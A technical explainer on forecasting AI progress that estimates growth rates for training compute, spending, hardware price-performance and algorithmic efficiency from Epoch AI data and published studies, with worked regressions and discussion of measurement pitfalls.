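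This raises the weight on compute in the formula. Epoch AI gives the Transformer's advantage in that comparison as 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the advantage grew roughly with the 0.4 power of compute. Effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, is the advantage times the compute, so it grows with the 1.4 power. In the running example, chips and spending together raise compute 3.75× a year, which becomes 6.4× with a weight of 1.4. The extra factor of 1.7 would look like algorithmic progress in the data, even in a year with no new algorithms. A measured algorithmic rate of 3× may already contain some of it, so a forecaster who uses both the higher weight and the measured rate risks counting the same gain twice. The exponent is uncertain because it comes from two points, both from training runs far smaller than commercial ones.

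Gains within the algorithmic driver don't reliably multiply either. Hernandez and Brown report that batch normalisation cut the compute needed to match a 2014-era image classifier 14-fold, and they credit sparsity with a gain of at least 4.3-fold. The product of these two gains is at least 60-fold, more than the 44-fold improvement they measured from all techniques together by 2019. The 14-fold figure is for a different performance target, which explains some of the mismatch, but they also warn that such gains may combine non-linearly. Measuring total algorithmic efficiency at a fixed level of performance is safer than estimating it by combining the gains from individual techniques.

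### Where bottlenecks belong

A laboratory can substitute between researchers and computers, either by running fewer, more carefully designed experiments or by testing many ideas with less thought. The CES formula therefore describes how laboratories produce better algorithms, and it affects the total through the future rate of algorithmic progress. The elasticity of substitution is not useful for dollars and FLOP per dollar, because a laboratory cannot trade one for the other.

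There is no settled estimate of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how the ratio of research compute to staff responded as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They estimated σ = 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are easy substitutes. Because larger models need larger experiments, they also tried replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run. That gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and σ = 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

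For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu lacked data and assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute, which keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant. They say the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. Either way, the same observations support opposite conclusions depending on what counts as an input.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) starts from σ = 1 and points out that the choice of σ matters more as compute grows faster than the number of scientists. It also describes a practical test that uses the translog, an approximation to the CES formula. The translog is the log of the weighted product plus a coefficient times the squared log ratio of the two inputs. If ordinary regression gives a coefficient close to zero, the weighted product is good enough.

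When σ is low, a forecast can depend on the weaker driver alone, as it does in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The model divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do, and combines them with σ = 0.61. AI progress helps research by widening the share of tasks AI can do (capability) and by getting more research out of each unit of compute (efficiency). Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 3.45 doublings on the capability side (interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 on the efficiency side (0.45 to 2.52). The long-run result depends only on the smaller number, whereas if the two drivers were multiplied, strong capability gains could make up for weak efficiency gains. The intervals are wide enough that either side could be the bottleneck, although efficiency was lower in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations.

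### Why fitting the total does not recover the drivers

A forecaster who fits several exponentials to a single series of capability scores, instead of choosing a formula, will usually get a good fit but learn little about the drivers.

In the example, two exponentials can closely match the sum of the three drivers for five years. The three drivers add up to 3, 7, 17.5, 46, 125.1 and 348.3 in years zero to five. Two exponentials, one starting at 1.78 and growing 2.85× a year and the other starting at 1.22 and growing 1.58× a year, add up to 3, 7, 17.5, 46, 125.0 and 346.4. The largest difference is about half a per cent, far smaller than the error in any measurement of AI capability. Yet the fitted model has the wrong number of drivers and the wrong growth rates, and by year ten its total is 8% too low.

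*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) uses this same problem as its standard example of a model whose parameters the data barely constrain. Only the total is observed, so if one rate is too low, another can be a little higher to compensate. In their analysis, each rate alone is almost completely undetermined, while certain combinations of rates are well determined. Predictions between the observed points tend to depend on those combinations, so they can still be good. But forecasts lie beyond the last point, where the effect of a small error in the fastest rate grows every year.

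The drivers' contributions are harder to separate if they multiply than if they add. If all three drivers grow steadily, their product is a single exponential, and growth factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 give exactly the same curve as 1.25, 3 and 3. Weighting the drivers doesn't help. The logarithm of each driver is a straight line in time, so a regression can't determine the weights unless the drivers sometimes change speed separately, such as in a year when spending jumps and chips do not. If the capability scale is arbitrary, so is the size of the weights, because squaring every score doubles them all. Tadepalli estimates only ratios of elasticities for the same reason, since a level of technology has no natural units.

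*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a formula with several of these problems to the task lengths of 15 leading AI models tested by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The formula sets the length of task a model can complete equal to its base ability × (1 + a reasoning term). If both components grow exponentially, this expands to a sum of two exponentials for the reasoning models. Two pairs of the formula's constants appear only as products, so no amount of data could separate them, and the fit relies on prior assumptions to choose their values. The average squared error was 14 times as large with exponential components as with S-shaped ones. This comparison is rough because the fitting procedure maximised something else, but it shows how much the assumed shape matters with so few models.

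The remedy is to measure the rates from other data. *Fitting a Sum of Exponentials to Numerical Data* notes that finding the amounts is usually a well-behaved linear problem when the rates are known, but becomes ill-conditioned (small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer) when they are not. For AI, this remedy means taking chip prices from sales data, spending from budgets and algorithmic efficiency from tests at fixed performance, and using capability scores only to estimate what remains. For error bars in models like these, *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) advises against the usual shortcut of treating the model as linear near its best fit. It recommends simulating many parameter sets that fit the data and looking at the spread of their predictions.

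## Measuring the growth of computing power and spending

Training compute depends on both hardware and spending, so a forecaster fits a trend to the compute used to train individual models, then works out how much of the growth came from each.

### Estimating the compute of one model

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* describes two methods. One counts the operations in the model's design. The other multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed they reach in practice, usually about a third.

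The methods agree closely for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. Its developers passed 1.2 million images through the network 90 times, and each image took 0.75 billion paired additions and multiplications per pass. Multiplying by 2 to count both operations in each pair, and by 3 because training also runs backwards through the network, gives just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The hardware method gives almost the same total, based on two GPUs, each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, running for five and a half days at a third of that speed.

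OpenAI aimed only for compute estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size barely affect a growth rate fitted over a decade in which compute rose more than a millionfold. An error that changes every estimate by the same factor doesn't affect the rate, because it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Errors that grow over time would bias the rate, and they are a real possibility now that the largest developers disclose less.

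### Fitting the line

If compute *C* grows at a constant rate, its logarithm rises along a straight line:

ln *C* = *a* + *r* × *t*,

where *t* is the release date in years and *r* is the log growth rate. Regression finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the data points, and the growth factor is e^*r*. The table applies this to five large language models, using compute estimates from Epoch AI.

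| Model | Years after GPT-3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Natural log of the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | 0 |
| PaLM | 1.85 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | 2.09 |
| GPT-4 | 2.80 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68 | 4.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 3.53 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 161 | 5.08 |
| Grok 4 | 5.12 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,613 | 7.39 |

For each model, the year and the log each differ from their averages, and the products of these two differences add up to 21.5. Dividing that total by the sum of the squared differences in years, 14.6, gives a slope of 1.48, which means growth of about 4.4× a year (e^1.48).

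Leaving out one model at a time gives growth estimates from 4.2× to 4.8×. Epoch AI calculates its intervals with the bootstrap, a more thorough version of this check. Each round draws models at random from the data set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then fits a new line. After about a thousand rounds, the middle 90% of the slopes form the 90% interval.

### Which models to include

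In 2024, Epoch AI fitted such lines to a database of 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counted as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, a record score on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or many users. It counted as frontier if it was among the ten models with the most training compute when it came out.

| Models | Period | Growth factor (90% interval) |
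|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Top ten at release, after a slowdown | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4 to 12.2) |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) |

The growth rate for notable language models is so high because early ones were small compared with the rest of the field. After they caught up, around the release of GPT-3, the largest ones grew at about the same pace as other frontier models.

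Changing the definition of "frontier" can move the growth estimate outside its bootstrap interval. Epoch AI's previous definition picked models that stood well above the average of their time, and on the same data it gives 3.7× (3.4 to 4.0) instead of 5.3×. The two intervals do not overlap because a bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of models, not the uncertainty about which models belong in it. The size of the top group matters much less, as any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty gives between 5.15× and 5.44×.

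Two programs that play the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, caused another problem. In the 2024 data, both used far more compute than other models of 2017, mostly to simulate games for training data. Including them barely changes the growth rate from a single line fitted to all the frontier models (5.26× with them, 5.30× without). But growth slowed around 2018, so a line with a bend fits the frontier models better. Because the two AlphaGo models come just before the bend, they make the earlier growth look faster and the later growth look slower. Including them lowers the rate after the bend from 4.2× to 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1).

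Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, but its more recent data make that decision look less important. The list behind its current chart puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. Those amounts are about a tenth and a twentieth of the compute of GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, so by this measure neither program is an outlier.

Epoch AI summarised the growth in training compute as 4× to 5× a year and tested this range on known models. Growth of 4× a year from GPT-3 would put the largest model at 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5× a year would put it at 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵. The test was a little easy to pass because GPT-4 was already in the data used to fit the growth rate. A forecaster using only data up to June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× a year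 for frontier models, a range too wide to be of much use.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. Compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Moore's Law with an 18-month doubling time would have given 12-fold growth, according to the original text, which AI Impacts reproduces. Compute therefore doubled about 5 times as often as under that version of Moore's Law, and about 7 times as often as under a two-year doubling time.

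The estimate that training compute grew 11.5× a year is out of date. If compute had kept growing at that rate from AlphaGo Zero onwards, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, some 45,000 times as much as Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that run would have cost more than $20 trillion.

Part of the explanation is that developers started with few chips. OpenAI reported that most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and that large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. A laboratory can go from eight chips to 100 quickly because the chips already exist and cost little compared with its budget. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that by about 10²² FLOP developers could no longer grow this easily and needed large, purpose-built clusters. OpenAI had warned that cost would eventually limit how many chips could be used in parallel.

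The end point is also doubtful. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, roughly 200 times Epoch AI's current figure, possibly because the two estimates count the simulated games differently. On Epoch AI's figure, compute grew only about 4.2× a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. But OpenAI and Epoch AI nearly agree on GNMT, and compute grew about 14,000-fold from AlexNet to GNMT in four years, or 11× a year. The very fast trend was probably real until 2016, and the AlphaGo Zero estimate made it look as if it had continued.

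### Training compute in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, defined as the top five by compute, has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×). This is a log growth rate of 1.61 (1.39 to 1.79). For notable models of every kind since 2010, Epoch AI's regression on 428 models gives 4.7× a year (4.3× to 5.2×), though the summary of the same analysis gives 4.4×. Release date explains 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so individual models often lie far from the trend line.

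Few observations cover the most recent part of the trend. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. A change in the growth rate during 2026 might therefore not be visible in the data yet.

### The cost of a training run

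Developers keep their chips after a training run ends, so the price of the chips overstates what the run cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charged each run only for the value its hardware lost while the run lasted. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as new ones improve in price-performance, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. The formula is

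cost of a run ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32,

where 0.32 is 0.14 converted to a natural logarithm. A 90-day run on $100 million of hardware costs about $8 million, plus electricity. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated $800 million to buy the hardware but $40 million for the run.

Across 41 frontier models, this cost grew 2.4× a year from 2016 to the end of 2023 (2.0 to 2.9). Pricing the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates roughly doubled the costs, but they grew at almost the same rate, 2.5× a year. Counting the full purchase price also gave almost the same growth. The growth rate depends more on the sample than on the accounting method. Without models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost Cottier and colleagues had to guess, growth was about 3× a year.

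These figures cover only the final run. The same study also estimated the whole development cost of four models, including experiments and failed attempts, and found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of that cost when shares and options were counted as pay. A laboratory's spending on a model could therefore grow at a different rate from the cost of its final run.

Costs have since grown faster. If they had grown 2.4× a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run of July 2025 would have cost about $300 million, but Epoch AI estimates $500 million for Grok 4. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. It doesn't say what period this covers, and its website still gives the 2.4× figure too, so forecasters need to know which one a source is using.

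### Splitting compute growth into spending and hardware

Multiplying the growth factors for training spending and price-performance should give the growth factor for compute per run. Spending grows 3.5× a year and price-performance, as measured by chip sales since 2023, grows 1.49×. The product is 5.2×, close to the measured 5×. In natural logs, spending contributes 1.25 and price-performance 0.40, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

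The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because compute growth is measured from 2020 and price-performance growth from 2023. Epoch AI has estimated both the compute and the cost, in 2023 dollars, of GPT-3 and Grok 4, so the growth rates can be compared over the period between those two models.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | Total growth | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
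| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,613-fold | 4.2× |
| Cost of the run | $2 million | $500 million | 250-fold | 2.9× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.5-fold | 1.44× |

Spending again accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute. The costs are rounded to one digit, so the growth in FLOP per dollar could be between 1.3× and 1.5×. Neither calculation is a fully independent check. Estimates of compute and of cost often start from the same chip-hours, so dividing one by the other mostly gives back the price and speed of the chips.

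The equality can also fail when developers change number formats. OpenAI's method counts every operation equally, whatever its number of bits, whereas the 1.49× figure excludes gains from switching to shorter numbers. If developers move training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, measured compute will grow faster than the product of spending and price-performance, even without more money or better hardware.

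Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into physical parts. Each year, chips became 1.41× faster, developers used 1.69× as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53× as long. In log terms, the number of chips contributed about 41% of the growth, training time 33% and chip speed 27%. More chips and longer runs both cost money, so this split, like the one by cost, shows that most of the growth came from spending. Growth in training time can't continue for long. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

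### Compute per run and total compute

The world's stock of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The newer rate fits the growth in spending, since capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

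The stock of chips in operation responds to changes in annual sales with a delay. Suppose sales are 1 unit in the first year, then 6, 15 and 37.5 in the next three. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock is 1, 7, 22 and 59.5, so in the last year it grows 2.7× while sales grow 2.5×. After a surge in sales, the stock keeps growing a little faster than sales for a while, so forecasters need to know which of the two a published figure describes.

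Compute per training run can grow twice as fast as total computing capacity because a single run uses a tiny share of it. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they could do 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, a thousand times as much as Grok 4's training needed. If they ran at a third of that speed, Grok 4's share would be 0.3%. If compute per run grows 5× a year and capacity 2.5×, this share doubles every year and would pass 10% in a little over five years.

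A developer's own chips limit it sooner than the world's total compute does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Developers' compute can grow faster than the world's if they take a larger share, but only until they have most of it. Two companies that together had 20% of the world's compute, growing 4× a year while the total grew 3×, would have about 80% within five years.

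Developers also divide their chips between uses. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments, not final training runs. A developer can therefore grow its training runs faster than its total compute by moving chips over from other work. Runs can also grow as the largest data centres do. According to Epoch AI, the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. With runs lasting 1.4× longer each year, that would allow a run at a single site to grow about 4.6× a year.

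Forecasting what the best model can do requires compute per training run, because that is the compute that goes into the model. Forecasting how many copies of a model can work at once requires total capacity. Research compute is used for experiments that lead to better algorithms, so it affects algorithmic progress, and its growth should not be counted as growth in training compute.

### What individual companies spend

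Company accounts show spending more directly, though they combine all uses of compute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI.

| Company and measure | Start | End | Growth factor |
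|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, power capacity | 0.2 GW (end of 2023) | 1.9 GW (end of 2025) | 3.1× |
| OpenAI, computing power in H100-equivalents | 103,000 (end of 2023) | 1.7 million (end of 2025) | 4.1× |
| OpenAI, compute spending | $16 billion (2025) | about $50 billion (2026, planned) | 3.1× |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion (first half of 2025) | $8.95 billion (first half of 2026) | 3.8× |
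| Anthropic, training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion (first half of 2025) | at least $5.93 billion (first half of 2026) | about 4.9× |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines a chip's H100-equivalent value as its quoted rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt.

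The Anthropic figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Spending on research and training appears to have grown faster than spending on serving customers, which rose about 2.3×. The split is an estimate, because Anthropic runs all its work on shared chips and doesn't publish a breakdown. The totals are more reliable. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting first-half spending leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter, in line with Epoch AI's figure.

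Spending on rented compute can also rise because rental prices rise. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% in 2026, so a dollar buys about 23% less time on the same chip. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which protects it from much of the increase. But demand exceeded those bookings in the third quarter, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Part of its 4× growth in spending therefore came from higher prices, and multiplying that rate by the 1.49× for chips would overstate the growth in its compute.

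## Measuring the growth of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic progress cannot be counted directly, as chips and spending can, so researchers usually fix a level of performance and track how much training compute the best available method needs to reach it. If reaching it takes *F*₀ operations at first and *F*₁ operations *n* years later, efficiency has grown by a factor of (*F*₀ ÷ *F*₁)^(1/*n*) a year. Efficiency therefore doubles in the time it takes the required compute to halve.

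Central estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from about 2× to about 60× a year. Part of that spread is noise from small samples, but most of it arises because the studies use the term for different measurements.

### Matching an old model with less compute

Hernandez and Brown, who found the 44-fold gain over AlexNet, set their target at AlexNet's score of 79.1%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among a model's top five guesses. They trained later image classifiers from public code until each one matched that score, then multiplied the operations per image by the number of images the model had processed. These models each set a new record for the least compute:

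| Model | Passes through the data, reduced by | Operations per pass, reduced by | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogleNet needed about 2.6 times as many operations per pass through the training data as AlexNet, but an eleventh as many passes. The 44-fold gain over seven years works out to 1.7× a year, so the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

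The measured gain depends on small decisions about training. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a new model adjusts its settings during training. This often raised the model's measured efficiency two- to fourfold, but they left AlexNet on its original schedule.

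Steady gains of this size also occur outside AI. Hernandez and Brown report that commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 optimisation problems, with hardware held fixed. However, the benchmark's designer ran one of the companies selling the solvers.

Later studies covered more models and, instead of retraining them, fitted an equation to published results. The equation relates performance to compute and release date, and the studies use it to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. Tadepalli summarises the two best-known studies. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for a given ImageNet score halves every 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25), which is an efficiency gain of 2.5× a year (1.4× to 8×). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu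 and others, covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving every 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3), or 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). This estimate is the source of the "3× a year" that most forecasts use.

The language-model result is less certain than its interval suggests. The equation assumes that algorithmic quality depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has the same algorithms at any moment. Parker Whitfill objected that this could badly bias the estimate, because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms, and a regression can attribute the effect of one to the other. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his article for Epoch AI. The article also gives a wider interval for the same study, 1.5× to 64×, calculated on updated data. According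 to Tadepalli, another statistical model, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), gives 3.6× a year (2.0× to 37×).

### Holding compute fixed on a capability scale

The best models get nearly everything right on most benchmarks within a year or two, which makes it hard to hold performance fixed for long. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then held compute fixed instead and asked how much capability rises each year.

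Their equation is

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* its training compute, *k* the capability gained per unit of log compute, and *b* the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Each generation has four models of different sizes built to the same recipe, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Subtracting *k* ln *F* from the capability of each frontier model leaves *b*, which rose 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute, a developer would have to increase ln *F* by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77 a year, which is a factor of 5.9. Ho and colleagues round this to 6× a year.

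| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Efficiency gain a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

The result is so sensitive to *k* because the algorithmic rate is calculated by subtracting the growth of physical compute from the growth of effective compute, and only the latter depends on *k*. Frontier capability rose about 0.55 units a year. Dividing by a *k* of 0.168 gives a log growth rate of 3.27 for effective compute. If physical compute grew 4.5× a year, a log rate of 1.50, the algorithmic rate is 1.77, or about 6× a year. With a *k* of 0.12, the same calculation gives 4.58 − 1.50 = 3.08, or about 22× a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

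Because of this subtraction, overestimating compute growth makes the algorithmic rate too low by the same amount in logs, leaving their sum unchanged. Anyone who uses an algorithmic rate from such a study should therefore pair it with the study's own compute growth. Pairing it with a higher compute figure from elsewhere would count some growth twice.

The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are tracked. Tracking the models with the highest *b* at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives about 9× a year (3× to 40×).

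### Splitting the fall in prices

The price of using a model offers another way in, because providers publish prices but rarely compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model they multiplied the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that providers charge for) by the lowest price on offer. They then fitted

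ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t*.

The logit, ln(*Y* ÷ (1 − *Y*)) for a score of *Y*, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. β₂ is the rate at which the log of the price changes at a fixed score.

The main estimates use only models on the price-performance frontier, meaning those that no earlier model beats on both score and price. Prices for a given score fell 5× to 12× a year on the two tests with enough data, and Gundlach and colleagues split this decline into the effects of competition, hardware and algorithms. Anyone can host a model whose weights are public, so competition should already have removed the profit from its price. They therefore attributed the decline for these open models to technical progress and the extra decline for all models to competition. They then divided the technical part by the improvement in hardware per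 dollar to estimate the contribution of algorithms.

| Test | Total decline a year | Hardware | Algorithms (90% interval) | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3× | 1.43× | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 1.15× |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 1.43× | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) | 2.5× |

On a log scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the decline on the science test and 48% on the mathematics test. Rahman's figure for hardware is a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.30, but Gundlach and colleagues mistakenly treat it as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. Using 1.30 raises the algorithmic rate on the science test to 3.5×, while the newer hardware estimate of 1.49× lowers it to 3.1×. Both changes are small relative to the interval.

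The restriction to frontier models matters far more. Across all open models, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2× a year. Better hardware alone should have lowered it faster, so this figure would mean that algorithms were getting worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the excluded models had other goals, such as speed.

These figures also describe the cost of running a model, whereas effective compute concerns training. A developer can use more training compute to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an Epoch AI estimate that reducing the compute needed to run a model by one order of magnitude takes one to two orders of magnitude more training compute. Some of the 3× may therefore come from larger training budgets, which a composite rate already includes under compute.

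*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares halving times of 8 months from Epoch AI, about 7½ months from the price study, and 6 months from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the gain at "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Epoch AI figure covers pre-training (the main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text) up to 2023, the price study covers running costs after that, and Amodei's figure is a guess.

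### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimates come from measuring how quickly other developers reproduce a capability once someone has reached it. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, combined scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, with compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

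The slopes for individual levels include 9×, 26×, 210× and 30,000× a year. Most of the lines rest on three to eight models, sometimes released within months of each other. Epoch AI gives an extreme example of how such short gaps can distort annual rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that fivefold gain becomes 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

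A commenter on the post objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result, since their developers had made up for weaker algorithms with extra compute, which exaggerates the progress of the next model to match them. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×, so these two models explain little of the speed. Other objections still apply, including that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, also get some of their score from extra compute during use, which the training figure doesn't include. Scher's own overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

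Unlike a leader, followers also know that the target is reachable, and they can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold reduction, excluding the compute used to train BERT. A developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so it cannot use distillation to reach a new level of capability. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

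The catch-up rate is the right rate for estimating how soon a small company could afford to train today's best model, but it is too high for forecasting progress at the frontier.

The measured rate also depends on the performance level and the task. In the price study, the cost of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× for the lowest band. Better training data can widen such gaps, because developers choose data that suits the skills people test. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, argues that Llama 2 probably still recalls obscure forum posts from 2008 better than the much newer Qwen3. On that task, measured algorithmic progress would be negative. Nobody wants this skill, so no benchmark tests it, and every estimate of algorithmic progress partly reflects how well developers have matched their training data to the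 benchmark.

Data seems to explain a lot of the growth in algorithmic efficiency. At 10× a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a millionfold gain, and Epoch AI doubts that the models' modest design differences could produce it. Direct evidence on how much data contributes is mixed. A large comparison that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites claims a tenfold gain for its own curated data set, but most of the older web data sets it tested were within a factor of three of each other.

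### Algorithms that help only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to account for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 reported in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by measuring the contributions of individual improvements. The researchers trained small Transformers with and without changes such as better ways of encoding word order or of keeping a network's signals in range. Most gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes since the LSTM, including the move to the Transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for data and other changes the researchers could not test, the total stayed under 100-fold.

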